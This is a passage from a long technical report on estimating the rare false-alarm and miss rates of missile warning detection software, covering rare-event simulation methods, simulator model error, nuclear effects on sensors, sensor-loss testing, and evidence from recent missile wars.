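Importance sampling makes false reports common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws conditions *x* from an altered distribution *q*, in which trouble is frequent, instead of the natural distribution *π*. Each run gets a weight, which is the natural probability of its conditions divided by their probability in the altered simulation. In the form given by Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, the estimate is

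$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{false report in run }k]\;\frac{\pi(x_k)}{q(x_k)}$$

The bracket equals 1 if the run ends in a false report and 0 otherwise.

In the worked example, the scores of quiet periods follow a bell curve, and the stricter threshold lies 5.61 standard deviations above their average. If the tester shifts the curve up by that amount, about half of the runs end in a false report. These runs have an average weight of about 1 in 50 million, and because they make up half of all runs, the estimated rate is half of that, which is the correct 1 in 100 million. About 650 runs give the precision that took 10 billion without the shift. Lank (1983), in *Theoretical aspects of importance sampling applied to false alarms*, found that the method could cut the number of runs a radar simulator needs from something like 10 billion to about 1,000.

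Simulation tests of automated driving have benefited too. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) simulated other cars cutting in ahead of an automated vehicle and made the dangerous cut-ins more frequent. A thousand simulated miles then contained as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million miles of real driving. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021), the surrounding cars behave dangerously only at a few chosen moments. Changing their behavior at every moment would make the weights of the runs very uneven, because each weight is the product of the ratios for all the moments in the run.

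The method depends on knowing what causes the errors. Suppose that half of a detector's false reports come from fires and half from electrical noise in the sensor, but the tester makes only the fires more common. The simulation will almost never produce the noise, so the estimate will be about half the true figure. Helal and Elvira warn that missing part of the failure region can make the weights unstable. It is more dangerous if the missed part never turns up in the simulation, because the runs then agree with each other and the wrong estimate looks precise.

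### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, a form of what engineers also call splitting, doesn't require the tester to know in advance where the errors are. It treats a rare event as a chain of likelier ones. For the worked detector it would go like this:

1. Simulate 1,000 ordinary ten-minute periods and rank them by the detector's score.
2. Keep the 100 highest. The score that separates them from the rest becomes a temporary threshold, which about 10% of ordinary periods exceed.
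3. Make small random changes to the conditions in those 100 periods, moving to less likely conditions only some of the time and rejecting any change that takes the score below the temporary threshold. Continue until there are 1,000 periods above it.
4. Rank these, keep the top 100, raise the threshold and repeat until it reaches the detector's real one.

Each stage has a probability of 0.1, so eight stages reach 0.1<sup>8</sup>, or 1 in 100 million. The first stage takes 1,000 runs and the other seven take 900 each, because 100 periods carry over from the stage before, for a total of 7,300 runs.

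The estimate has a larger error than the 10% that the 10 billion runs would give. Even if every run were independent, 7,300 runs would give a typical error of about 27%, and reducing it to 10% would take about 53,000 runs. The actual error is larger because each changed period resembles the one it came from. In Zuev's first example, 9,100 runs gave an estimate of 1.58 in 10 billion when the true probability was 1 in 10 billion. In a harder example with 1,000 uncertain inputs, estimates from about 30,000 runs still had a scatter of 74%. For a warning system, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two is tolerable if the limit is a factor of 100 away.

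Air traffic researchers have measured the saving in runs on a less extreme problem. In *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation* (2016), subset simulation used 10,000 runs to estimate the chance that two aircraft come too close, with a scatter of about 4%. Plain simulation had a scatter of 48% with the same number of runs and needed a million runs to match subset simulation. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), companies that test automated driving say they already use similar techniques, but that scenarios with very many variables remain a problem.

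*Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) states that the temporary thresholds must close in smoothly on the real failures. The method therefore suits errors such as mistaking a warm cloud for a rocket plume, because the simulated cloud can be made to look slightly more like a plume at each step. It does not suit a switch in the wrong position, like the one that sent out simulated data as real in March 1980, because the switch has no intermediate settings.

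### Extrapolating from high scores

Extreme value fitting uses the scores that came close to the threshold to estimate how often a score will cross it. Under fairly general conditions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high level *u* follow one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution:

$$P(\text{score}>u+y)=P(\text{score}>u)\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here *σ* sets the scale of the excesses, and the shape *ξ* sets how quickly the probability of high scores falls as the score increases. If *ξ* is positive, the probability falls slowly, and if it is negative, there is a highest possible score. The tester estimates *σ* and *ξ* from simulated scores, recorded scores, or both.

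The trouble is how sensitive the answer is to *ξ*. Suppose that a tester has a million quiet periods, of which 1,000 score above *u*, and the best fit is *ξ* = 0 with a false report once in about 1,900 years. With 1,000 high scores, the 95% interval for *ξ* runs from about −0.06 to 0.06. If the average excess stays the same, the two ends of that interval give very different answers:

| Shape *ξ* | False attack reports |
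|---|---|
| −0.06 | once in 820,000 years |
| 0 | once in 1,900 years |
| 0.06 | once in 185 years |

All three are compatible with the same million periods, which would take 19 years to record at one every ten minutes. The method is useful for extending a record by a factor of ten or so, but gives only weak evidence for claims about millennia. It also assumes that the highest scores have the same kinds of causes as other high scores.

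### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely path to a failure. A learning program controls the random parts of the simulation, such as the weather or the behaviour of other vehicles, and is trained to make the system fail. It scores higher for using probable disturbances and loses points if the system doesn't fail. The further the system was from failing, the more points it loses. For missile warning, the program might control clouds, sun angle and sensor faults, and the failure would be a false attack report.

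*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. A failure was defined as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a failure in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Plain simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. In some of the three-aircraft cases, the systems gave all three pilots the same climb rate, so the aircraft gained no separation. The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it.

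The 18%, like a red team's success rate, is not an error rate. For the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the program had missed one.

A variant looks for cases where one system fails and another doesn't, which would suit a warning developer who updates the software every six months. From 10 of the 2,700 starting positions, the program found near collisions under ACAS X that the older system, TCAS, would have avoided. From 22, it found near collisions under TCAS that ACAS X would have avoided. The 10 are more useful to a developer because they are the cases where the replacement is worse.

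### Samplers that learn where the failures are

Recent work trains generative models, the kind of software that produces images, to produce failures. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests one on the software that drives a commercial truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in ahead, and random errors distorted the truck's estimate of its own position. Plain simulation produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which shows only that the collision rate is probably below 0.15%. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. The generative model, a diffusion model that learns to turn random noise into dangerous sensor errors, caused one in 3.1% of runs.

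The lower figure is arguably the better result, because the stress tester kept finding variations on one pattern that required improbable sensor errors, whereas the diffusion model found more varied and more likely collisions. Four of the diffusion model's nine collisions were physically unavoidable by the time braking was needed, and the planner's errors caused the other five.

Learned samplers can miss failures as well. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared a diffusion model with the cross-entropy method, an older way of adjusting importance sampling in rounds. At a simulated intersection, the cross-entropy method missed whole groups of crashes that were prominent in plain simulation. But *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), which also describes a version about 90 times faster, reports that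 the original diffusion model covered only 43% of the known crashes in one of four scenarios. The researchers could measure coverage because their simple simulated drivers crashed often enough for plain simulation to provide a reference set, which a tester working at an error rate of 1 in 100 million would not have.

Helal and Elvira address this weakness by training several samplers at once and penalizing them for overlapping, so that they spread out over different groups of failures. The method draws some training runs from a broad distribution to explore regions that no sampler has reached. It needs no examples of failure to start, which matters for a system that may never have produced one. It also computes the weights that importance sampling requires, so it estimates the probability of failure as well as finding failures.

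### The error that more runs leave untouched

All these methods reduce sampling error, the scatter that comes from having too few runs, but they do not change model error, the difference between the simulator and the real world.

Sunlight reflected from cloud tops caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983. If a simulator's developers had included fires, volcanoes and sensor noise but hadn't thought of such reflections, importance sampling couldn't make the reflections more frequent, because they would have zero probability in the simulator. Subset simulation would never reach them, and a stress test would find only the most likely failure that the simulator could produce. Extreme value fitting would do no better unless the recorded data already included such a reflection.

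Suppose the simulation gives one false attack report in 1,900 years, but in reality a reflection fools the detector once in 40 years. The true rate is then nearly 50 times the estimate. Running the simulation longer would narrow the error bar around 1,900 years and make the result more misleading. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives error bounds for weighted estimates that hold for any finite number of runs, but these bounds cover only sampling error, not differences between the simulation and reality.

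A simulation that varied sun angle and cloud height, with roughly the right physics, might well have revealed the problem before the satellite encountered it. This is a good reason to vary more conditions in a stress test than seem necessary, although doing so won't reveal causes that nobody has thought of.

ACAS X provides a milder example of model error, in the other direction. Lee and colleagues simulated perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, and left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots look for other aircraft. They concluded that sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft were even rarer in reality than their model predicted.

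### Checking a simulator against records

An obvious way to check a simulator is to compare its error rates with measured ones. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* did this for one roundabout. The simulated traffic had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 in police records, and the types and severity of the crashes also matched. Matching the types matters because the total can be right even when the rates for individual types are wrong.

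Missile warning has no such record of false attack reports, but it does have many false tracks. There are more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, so a tester can compare simulated and recorded false tracks by season, region and cause, using months of data that the simulator's developers never saw. Training a separate program to tell simulated sensor data from real data would also help. If that program succeeds easily, the detector may be reacting to the same differences.

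Developers can also stage events to test the simulator. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, describes how the ACAS X team flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct its simulation tools. The simulated encounters came from a statistical model of nine months of American radar tracks. A missile warning tester could similarly use data from announced launches to correct a simulator, but could not stage a hundred launches at once.

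By a standard result, the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next event has a cause nobody has seen is about the number of causes that appear only once in the records divided by the number of events. Suppose investigators trace 6,000 false tracks and find 18 causes that occurred once each. About 0.3% of new false tracks, or roughly 200 a year, would then have an unknown cause. The figure of one false report in 1,900 years would hold only if fewer than about 1 in 400,000 of those tracks became attack reports. No simulator can confirm that rate, because it doesn't include the unknown causes.

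### Putting the remaining doubt into the number

A simple way to include the doubt is to average over the possibility that the simulator is incomplete. The table assumes that an incomplete simulator has missed something that causes a false attack report once in 20 years, which is an invented figure:

| Confidence that the simulator covers every important cause | Average rate of false attack reports |
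|---|---|
| 100% | once in 1,900 years |
| 99% | once in 980 years |
| 95% | once in 330 years |
| 80% | once in 96 years |

At 95% confidence, about a sixth of the final rate comes from the simulation and the rest from doubt about the simulation. The operating record limits how pessimistic the 20-year figure can be, but ten years without an error would still be consistent with a much worse figure.

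Doubt about known causes is easier to handle. The tester can vary uncertain inputs, such as how brightly clouds reflect, and report the spread of results as well as the average. *Distribution Bounds on the Conditional ROC in a Poisson Field of Interferers* (2025) shows why radar tests need to report the spread, since a radar's false alarm probability differs from one environment to another. An average probability of 1 in 100 million might mean 1 in a million in 1% of environments and almost zero elsewhere. A radar that stayed in one of the worse environments would raise a false alarm about once in 19 years.

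Warner and colleagues instead made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that sensor errors were as large as a safety requirement would allow, so a truck whose sensors meet the requirement should do at least as well. This is sensible when the size of a known error is uncertain. But allowing for larger random noise would not cover a reflection that looks like a rocket plume, which is a different kind of error.

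### What a simulated result can claim

An error rate estimated by simulation should be reported with the conditions that were simulated, as in "in this simulator, with these distributions of weather, fires and sensor faults, the detector raises a false attack report once in 1,900 years, give or take 10%." Without those conditions, the claim is unsupported.

Simulation is more reliable for ranking designs than for estimating their error rates. Lee and colleagues reprint official comparisons of two aircraft collision-avoidance systems, ACAS X and TCAS, on three sets of simulated encounters, the largest with 75 million. The chance of a near collision with TCAS varied by a factor of about 190 between the sets, so none of those figures can be taken as the rate in real traffic. But the chance was lower with ACAS X on all three sets, by 17% to 54%, and in a separate set ACAS X roughly halved the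 number of aircraft receiving alerts. A ranking can still be wrong if something the simulator leaves out affects one design more than the other. For example, a filter that relies on brightness and one that relies on motion would respond very differently to sunlight reflecting off a cloud, so a simulator without the reflection could rank them in the wrong order.

A list of failures to fix depends least on the simulator's probabilities, because a tester can check each failure against the real software and, sometimes, real sensor data. Someone still has to decide which failures are worth fixing. For example, ACAS X could have intervened earlier against sudden manoeuvres, but this would have meant more alerts for everyone, and Lee and colleagues thought the manoeuvres too rare to justify that. A warning developer faces a similar trade-off, because raising the threshold to remove a simulated false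 alarm may cause the system to miss real launches. The developer should therefore rerun the tests for missed detections after every such fix.

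## Testing for nuclear explosions and damaged sensors

A warning system may have to keep working after nuclear weapons start exploding. An attacker could set off one warhead high above the atmosphere to blind the sensors before launching the rest. After a first wave had landed, a president would still need to know about a second. The explosions might also come from a war between other countries, in which case a report of an attack on the United States would be a false alarm. In each case the detector receives data unlike anything in a peacetime test.

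### What an explosion does to the data

Warning satellites look for the infrared heat of a rocket motor, and a nuclear fireball is much larger and hotter. *Nuclear Blackout of Tactical Communications* (Berberet, 1976), a guide for US Army instructors, describes a fireball near the ground that stays very hot for several minutes while it rises to about 10 km. Its glare could hide a nearby launch. Software trained on skies without nuclear explosions might also mistake the fireball for a missile, although the fireball climbs at only about 60 metres a second at first. Public figures for how much of a satellite's view one fireball would block are hard to find.

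A nuclear explosion disrupts radar by ionising the air, or knocking electrons loose from its atoms. The free electrons absorb energy from a radar wave, which weakens the echo, and bend the wave's path, which causes an error in the missile's measured position. *Radio and Radar Effects*, a chapter of a standard handbook on nuclear weapons, says that most of the widespread and lasting absorption happens in a layer about 16 km deep, centred about 65 km up. A warning radar's beam has to cross that layer to reach a missile in space. Waves that stay below 25 km are hardly affected, according to the Defense Nuclear Agency's *Radio Frequency Signal Degradation Relevant to Communications and Radar Systems* (1978).

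The height of the explosion largely determines how far the damage spreads. Below about 25 km, the main obstacle is the fireball. Above about 80 km, the ionised region is hundreds of kilometres across and lasts for hours or tens of hours. Electrons can also follow the Earth's magnetic field and ionise the air at a matching point in the opposite hemisphere, so an explosion on the other side of the equator could block a radar's view.

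The longest of these times come from work on radio and would overstate the effect on radar, because absorption in decibels is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the frequency. A signal at 430 megahertz, about where the big American warning radars transmit, loses around 1/1,800 as many decibels as a short-wave signal at 10 megahertz. The radars should therefore recover much sooner than short-wave radio. How much sooner depends on the weapon and the altitude, and the handbook warns that descriptions of "typical" changes are often not very meaningful.

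A high-altitude nuclear explosion sends out a brief electromagnetic pulse that can damage equipment on the ground. CSIS's *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions* puts the height for the strongest pulse at about 75 km. Higher explosions produce a weaker pulse over a larger area.

In the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2026), Garretson and Harrison describe a one-megaton nuclear explosion 400 km up. The Earth shields about 80% of the satellites in low orbit from the first flash, but the other 20%, about 2,200 satellites, are at high risk of failing immediately. Electrons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field then raise the radiation in parts of low orbit to 1,000 to 10,000 times its normal level. Garretson and Harrison expect most commercial satellites there to fail within a day. RAND's *The Effects of High Altitude Nuclear Explosions on Non Military Satellites* (2025) also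 studied an explosion at 400 km. According to HSToday, it found that only 110 kilotons would put about 20% of low-orbit satellites at immediate risk. The two percentages presumably match because both depend on how many satellites are in view of the explosion.

These estimates are for commercial satellites, and military ones should have better shielding. Garretson and Harrison think X-rays from the explosion could still cause faults at 20,000 km, but most current infrared warning satellites orbit higher, at about 36,000 km. The Space Development Agency's new missile-tracking satellites fly in low orbit and would be much more exposed.

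A nuclear explosion can disrupt a satellite's data link even if the satellite is undamaged. Ionised debris from the explosion forms filaments that last about an hour, and signals passing through them fade and flicker rapidly. Berberet was especially concerned about links to satellites in geostationary orbit, the high orbit where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. The software on the ground could receive incomplete, late or garbled data, and would receive nothing from a ground station that a warhead had destroyed.

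| Effect | Reach | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Fireball from a small weapon near the ground | a few kilometres | intense heat for several minutes, some radio interference for over an hour |
| Ionised air from an explosion above 80 km | hundreds of kilometres | hours to tens of hours for radio, less for radar |
| Electromagnetic pulse | hundreds of kilometres or more | an instant, but damage lasts until repair |
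| Direct radiation in orbit | certain destruction within 16 km, possible faults to 20,000 km | an instant, but damage may be permanent |
| Trapped electrons | much of low orbit | steep fall over 10 to 20 days, then a remnant for a year or more |

### What the high-altitude tests recorded

Real data come mainly from American tests in 1958 and 1962 and Soviet tests in 1961 and 1962. In the best known, Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead above Johnston Atoll in the Pacific on 9 July 1962. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Nuclear Detonations in Space*, the explosion knocked out hundreds of streetlights in Honolulu, more than 1,300 km away. Public accounts disagree about its height. The Review gives 250 miles (400 km), while CSIS gives 300 km.

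The Space Review's *Remembering Starfish Prime* reports that nine of the 25 satellites in orbit at the time of the nuclear test were lost. One was Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite, whose solar panels and timer were damaged. A later paper by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon office for countering weapons of mass destruction, attributes the early losses to long-lived electrons that the test injected into the space around the Earth.

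All nine satellite losses came from one explosion, so nine out of 25 is closer to the result of a single trial than to a failure rate. Those satellites also had little in common with today's. The first Defense Support Program satellite didn't fly until 1970, so the tests provide no record of how an operational infrared warning satellite behaves near a nuclear fireball. Any surviving radar recordings come from equipment no longer in use. The tests also involved one weapon at a time, whereas an attack could involve hundreds. According to the handbook, changes in air chemistry greatly complicate any analysis of multiple explosions.

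Better data would be hard to collect because the United States has belonged since 1963 to a treaty that bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere and outer space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. President Trump ordered the Pentagon in 2025 to resume nuclear testing, but underground explosions would not produce the ionised air or trapped electrons that a warning sensor would have to look through.

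### How engineers test the hardware

Engineers reproduce the effects separately. To imitate years of radiation, they expose electronic parts to gamma rays from a cobalt-60 source. To imitate the flash, they use machines that fire short bursts of X-rays. For the electromagnetic pulse, they put equipment inside or beneath a large array of conductors and discharge a pulse through the conductors. For ionised air, they compute how a signal would fade and scatter on its way through, then feed the distorted signal to a real receiver.

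Companies sell some of this testing as a service. Axios' *Why D.C. defense experts wrestled with a simulated space nuke* (2026) describes a war game designed and run by Fuse, a fusion-energy company that announced a radiation-testing facility in New Mexico in April 2026. Players faced a nuclear explosion in space twice, first with poorly shielded American equipment and then with better shielding, and Axios called the difference stark. Fuse sells radiation tests, so its game is weak evidence of how much shielding helps.

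Such tests establish whether the hardware survives, but a trained model also needs the hardware to keep producing data like those it learned from. An infrared camera can pass a radiation test because it still takes pictures, even if they now contain thousands of bright specks, and the model may misclassify some of them as rocket motors. Testers could save the camera's output during and after each exposure and run the detector on it, which would cost little compared with the exposure itself. This would still test only one part and one effect at a time, whereas in a war the detector might get specks from the camera, a fireball in the picture and a flickering link all at once. The scattering codes can simulate the flickering, but as with any simulator, their accuracy is uncertain when there are few real measurements to check them against.

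### Why peacetime error rates don't carry over

Let *d* be the share of attacks in which an explosion has already disturbed the sensors before the launches that the system has to report. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the probability of missing an attack with undisturbed sensors and *m*<sub>1</sub> the probability with disturbed ones. The overall miss rate is

$$m=(1-d)\,m_0+d\,m_1$$

Suppose that one attack in five opens with an explosion that blinds the sensors. The detector in the worked example misses 0.1% of attacks in normal conditions. If it misses half of those that begin with an explosion, its overall miss rate is about 10%, a hundred times the tested figure. Recording more peacetime launches only narrows the estimate of *m*<sub>0</sub>, the miss rate in normal conditions. Without evidence about *m*<sub>1</sub>, the miss rate after an explosion, a tester can only place the overall rate between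 0.08% and 20%.

The same reasoning applies to false alarms, except that crews and officials who have just learned of a nuclear explosion somewhere will believe an alarm much more readily than they did in any peacetime trial.

A simple threshold rule also does worse when noise rises, but an engineer can calculate by how much. A trained model is hard to predict on data far from its training examples, and it may give a wrong answer with high confidence.

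### Recognising unfamiliar data

One response is an out-of-distribution detector, a program that scores how much the current input differs from the training data and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. The detector has its own false alarm and missed-detection rates. If it wrongly flags one ordinary ten-minute period in 10,000, crews will see about five needless flags a year. To estimate how often it misses strange data, testers can withhold several kinds of unusual data from the developers, such as recordings of solar storms, auroras and failing camera pixels, and count how many the detector flags. It is an assumption that a detector that flags these would also flag a nuclear explosion.

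The hardest inputs for such a program are those that look normal but are wrong. A radar beam bent by ionised air can still produce a neat track whose predicted impact point is wrong. Comparing the track with one from another sensor guards against this better than checking whether it looks familiar.

Satellites that detect nuclear explosions may provide a more direct trigger for distrusting sensor data. SpaceNews lists them alongside the missile warning satellites in the American nuclear command system. If they report an explosion, the warning software could mark all data from the affected region as suspect for a set time, and the model would not have to detect that its own output was unreliable. However, an attack could disable these satellites too.

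Once a check flags the data as abnormal, the system needs a planned fallback, usually simpler software that uses fixed thresholds and the ordinary equations of missile flight. The fallback can't recover detections lost to ionised air, but its errors are more predictable. Testers should measure its error rates separately. They should also time the switch, since a president may have about three minutes to decide how to respond to a missile from a nearby submarine. Running both programs all the time avoids most of the switching delay. Conditions during an attack could change every minute, so the system should return to the learned model only after the data have looked normal for a while. Otherwise, the crew's display could flip repeatedly between two answers.

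### Removing sensors one at a time

Testers can find out how much the software depends on each sensor by replaying recorded launches with that sensor's data removed. Ten sensors require ten tests, which can all use the same launches. If the software detects all of 299 launches without a given sensor, testers can be 95% confident that its miss rate without that sensor is below 1%. To claim this for all ten sensors, each removed in turn, with the same overall confidence, they can limit each test to a 0.5% chance of error, which requires 528 launches, all detected in every test.

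A nuclear explosion would disable sensors in groups, so it makes sense for tests to also remove all the data that passes through one ground station, or every radar that covers the same patch of sky. Ten sensors can fail in more than 1,000 combinations, including 45 pairs. A computer could test them all, but few would resemble the effects of a real explosion.

The model's output also depends on how a sensor fails. If the software replaces missing values with zeros, data from a dead infrared satellite look the same as data from a sky with no hot objects, and the model may report with confidence that nothing is happening. Testers should simulate each sensor going silent, repeating frozen values, producing random noise and sending data late.

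Evaluators should run these tests on data from quiet days as well as from launches. Developers who train a model on simulated attacks will probably include sensor failures in them, since that is realistic. If sensors rarely fail in the rest of the training data, the model can learn that a missing sensor means an attack. Its attack score would then rise whenever a satellite went down for maintenance. Removing a sensor's data from a quiet day would reveal this problem.

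### When a lost sensor counts as a sign of attack

Officers have deliberately followed a similar rule. By Blair's account, NORAD in a crisis would have treated an unexplained outage like an alarm, so one outage could have satisfied the two-of-three rule. Barrett and colleagues quote a Russian source with a similar view, that an attack on key parts of the early warning system could count as the delivery of a first strike.

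The rule makes some sense because an attacker would want to blind the sensors first, but sensors also fail for ordinary reasons, much more often than they produce false attack reports. Barrett and colleagues noticed that outages were about as frequent and as long as the display conferences on possible threats, so they treat an unresolved display conference in a crisis as equivalent to the signs that would normally lead to a threat assessment conference.

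If outages come at the average rate of those conferences, 143 a year, about five will happen by chance in a 13-day crisis. Taking 3.5 minutes as the average time to explain one, about one in 20 remains unexplained after ten and a half minutes. For the worked detector and a 1% chance of attack, the effect is:

| What counts as a sign of attack | False signs expected in 13 days | Chance that a sign is real |
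|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | 0.019 | 35% |
| Alarms, and outages unexplained after 10.5 minutes | 0.27 | 3.5% |
| Alarms and all outages | 5.1 | 0.2% |

Counting every sensor outage as an alarm would multiply the false alarm rate about 270-fold, and counting only persistent outages would raise it about 15-fold. Even if every attack began by knocking out a sensor, an outage would be only about 370 times as likely during an attack as without one, compared with 100,000 times for an alarm. The rule that Blair described gave outages and alarms the same weight.

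A single cause other than an attack can also disrupt several sensors at once. In May 1967, radio noise from a solar storm disrupted the northern warning radars, and officers at first suspected Soviet jamming. A nuclear explosion in space would cause much larger outages, even if it were not the start of an attack on the United States.

American officials seem poorly prepared for a nuclear explosion in space. Military Times' *US ‘not prepared’ to respond to nuclear attacks in space, report says* (2026) describes two war games that the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, held in May 2025 with former officials and people from the satellite industry. The players tested three draft contingency plans against four scenarios. In the first, they suspected that Russia had a nuclear weapon in orbit. They found American detection tools too weak to confirm it and the risk of premature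 escalation high. In the second, Russia declared its weapon and used it for blackmail. In the third, a weapon exploded in low orbit, and in the fourth, China set one off in geostationary orbit as a demonstration during a crisis over Taiwan. The council concluded that the United States has no tested plan for detecting, managing or recovering from an enemy's nuclear weapon in orbit.

The Taiwan scenario is the most worrying for missile warning. An explosion in geostationary orbit affects the target and the satellites near it, and American infrared warning satellites use that orbit. If one of them stopped transmitting, officials would face a crisis, a nuclear explosion and a lost sensor, even though no missile was heading for the United States. Under the rule Blair described, this combination would be enough for a high-confidence warning.

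War games with a few dozen people can't supply an error rate, and these covered satellites in general rather than warning crews. The players were former officials working without classified information, and the think tank wants Congress to fund new capabilities. In March 2026, US Space Command held its own classified exercise on a nuclear explosion in orbit, with more than 60 companies. Radio New Zealand's *NZDF in wargame based on Russian nuke taking out satellites* (2026) reported New Zealand's part in it. Planning may have advanced since the war games, but if there is still no settled procedure, testers have no standard for scoring the software or the crew.

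A government can at least measure the frequency of outages in peacetime. If it logged every sensor loss, along with the cause and how long the cause took to find, it would know within a year or two the most that an unexplained outage could count as evidence of an attack. The log should also include every time a program shuts itself off because its data look unfamiliar, since the effect on the crew is the same as losing a sensor.

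## Using conventional missile wars as evidence

The infrared satellites that watch for a nuclear attack also watch conventional wars. Since 1991 they have had hundreds of ballistic missile launches to detect, most of them made without notice by forces that wanted the missiles to reach their targets. Test ranges can't provide launches like these, but the missiles flew short distances with conventional warheads, so testers have to work out which error rates they can estimate from them.

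| War | Ballistic missiles | Source of the count | Rough flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq against Israel and Saudi Arabia, 1991 | 88 | US military | 7 minutes |
| Iraq against the US-led coalition, 2003 | 9 engaged by Patriot batteries | Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body | 3 minutes |
| Iran against Israel, April 2024 | about 120 | Israeli military | 12 minutes |
| Iran against Israel, October 2024 | about 180 | Israeli military | 12 minutes |
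| Iran against Israel, June 2025 | about 550 | Israeli military | 12 minutes |
| Russia against Ukraine, 12 to 19 October 2026 | about 60 in the disputed attacks | Ukraine's president and press reports | 5 minutes or less |

Almost every count goes back to a government involved in the war.

### Iraq's Scuds in 1991

American accounts of the Gulf War credit the Defense Support Program satellites with detecting all 88 Scud missiles, although the satellites were designed to detect intercontinental missiles. Each satellite spun to sweep its telescope across the Earth every ten seconds. A Scud's motor burned for over a minute, so a satellite could observe it several times.

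Detecting all 88 Scud launches implies a miss rate below 3.3% with 95% confidence, by the usual formula. That is a good result for this type of missile, but the launch count came partly from the same satellites. A missile that took off undetected and broke up over the desert would have been missing from both the launch total and the count of misses.

The best-known missed detection of the war happened further down the warning chain. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A nearby Patriot air defence battery never fired. Congress's auditors traced the failure to the battery's clock. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, which it could not store exactly, and after running continuously for 100 hours its clock was wrong by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched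 for the missile in the wrong place and dropped the track. Corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

Replaying every Scud launch on a freshly started computer would never have revealed this fault, which depended on how many hours the computer had run since its last restart.

### Patriot's false targets in 2003

The 2003 invasion of Iraq provides a count of false alarms with a rough denominator, which the other wars mostly lack. According to the Defense Science Board's 2005 review, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft. The software classified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and both crew members died. The system misidentified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and its pilot died. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired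 on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it.

Two false engagements in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, with a 95% interval from one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. Not every sortie passed within a battery's range, so the rate among those that did was higher. At one in 20,000, a trial with 1,000 friendly aircraft would have about a 95% chance of recording no error.

Yet two of the 11 targets that the batteries fired at (18%) were friendly, and people died as a result. Friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, which created the base-rate problem described in earlier sections. The Board observed that the system worked largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust it. That suits a heavy missile attack, but this war involved only nine missiles.

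### Iran's missiles

Iran's attacks on Israel in 2024 and 2025 provide many more launches, but fewer of them were surprises. In April 2024 Iran sent drones, which took hours to arrive, ahead of its ballistic missiles. That October, American officials warned publicly of an imminent attack hours before it came. By the time the satellites detected a plume, everyone concerned expected one. A crew expecting an attack can accept weak evidence, so its miss rate will be lower than on a quiet night.

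Conventional missile wars produce launches quickly, but they are too short to reveal much about the false alarm rate. The June 2025 war lasted 12 days. Even if there had been no false attack reports in that time, we could conclude only that they occur fewer than about 91 times a year.

Israel's public alert system makes mistakes in wartime. On 11 October 2023, sirens and phone messages sent much of northern Israel to shelter from a nonexistent air attack from Lebanon. The military attributed the alerts to an error. This false alarm in the public alert system is not evidence about the satellites' accuracy, and the public figures for Iran's attacks don't include a comparable list of such errors.

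The 2026 war with Iran may also have affected missile warning in Ukraine. Sources told CBS News that the United States had already failed once that year to pass on intelligence about Russian ballistic launches, citing a need to focus more resources on the Middle East (*U.S. may have withheld warnings to Ukraine of Russian strikes*). If that explanation is accurate, a detector's miss rate in one region can depend on events in another. Testing the software on one launch at a time would not show this.

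### Ukraine, October 2026

Ukraine gets its warnings of Russian ballistic launches from the United States. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, an aviation expert interviewed in RBC-Ukraine's *Альтернативы раннему предупреждению о баллистике от США нет*, says US satellites detect a burning motor 10 to 20 seconds after launch. The data then go to a ground station in Colorado and through European relays to the displays that Ukrainian forces use. He estimates that this gives six to ten minutes of warning, which must include notice of Russian preparations, since a missile with a range of 500 km lands about five minutes after launch.

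Shortly after 10 p.m. on 12 October 2026, five S-400 missiles hit Kyiv before the sirens and phone alerts went off, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russian missiles slip through Kyiv's air defenses without warning* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Ukraine's partners had sent no warning. He later said they had also sent none for the attacks on 13 October and during part of 14 October, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Rubio cannot confirm whether Ukraine missed U.S. warning before Kyiv strike* (2026).

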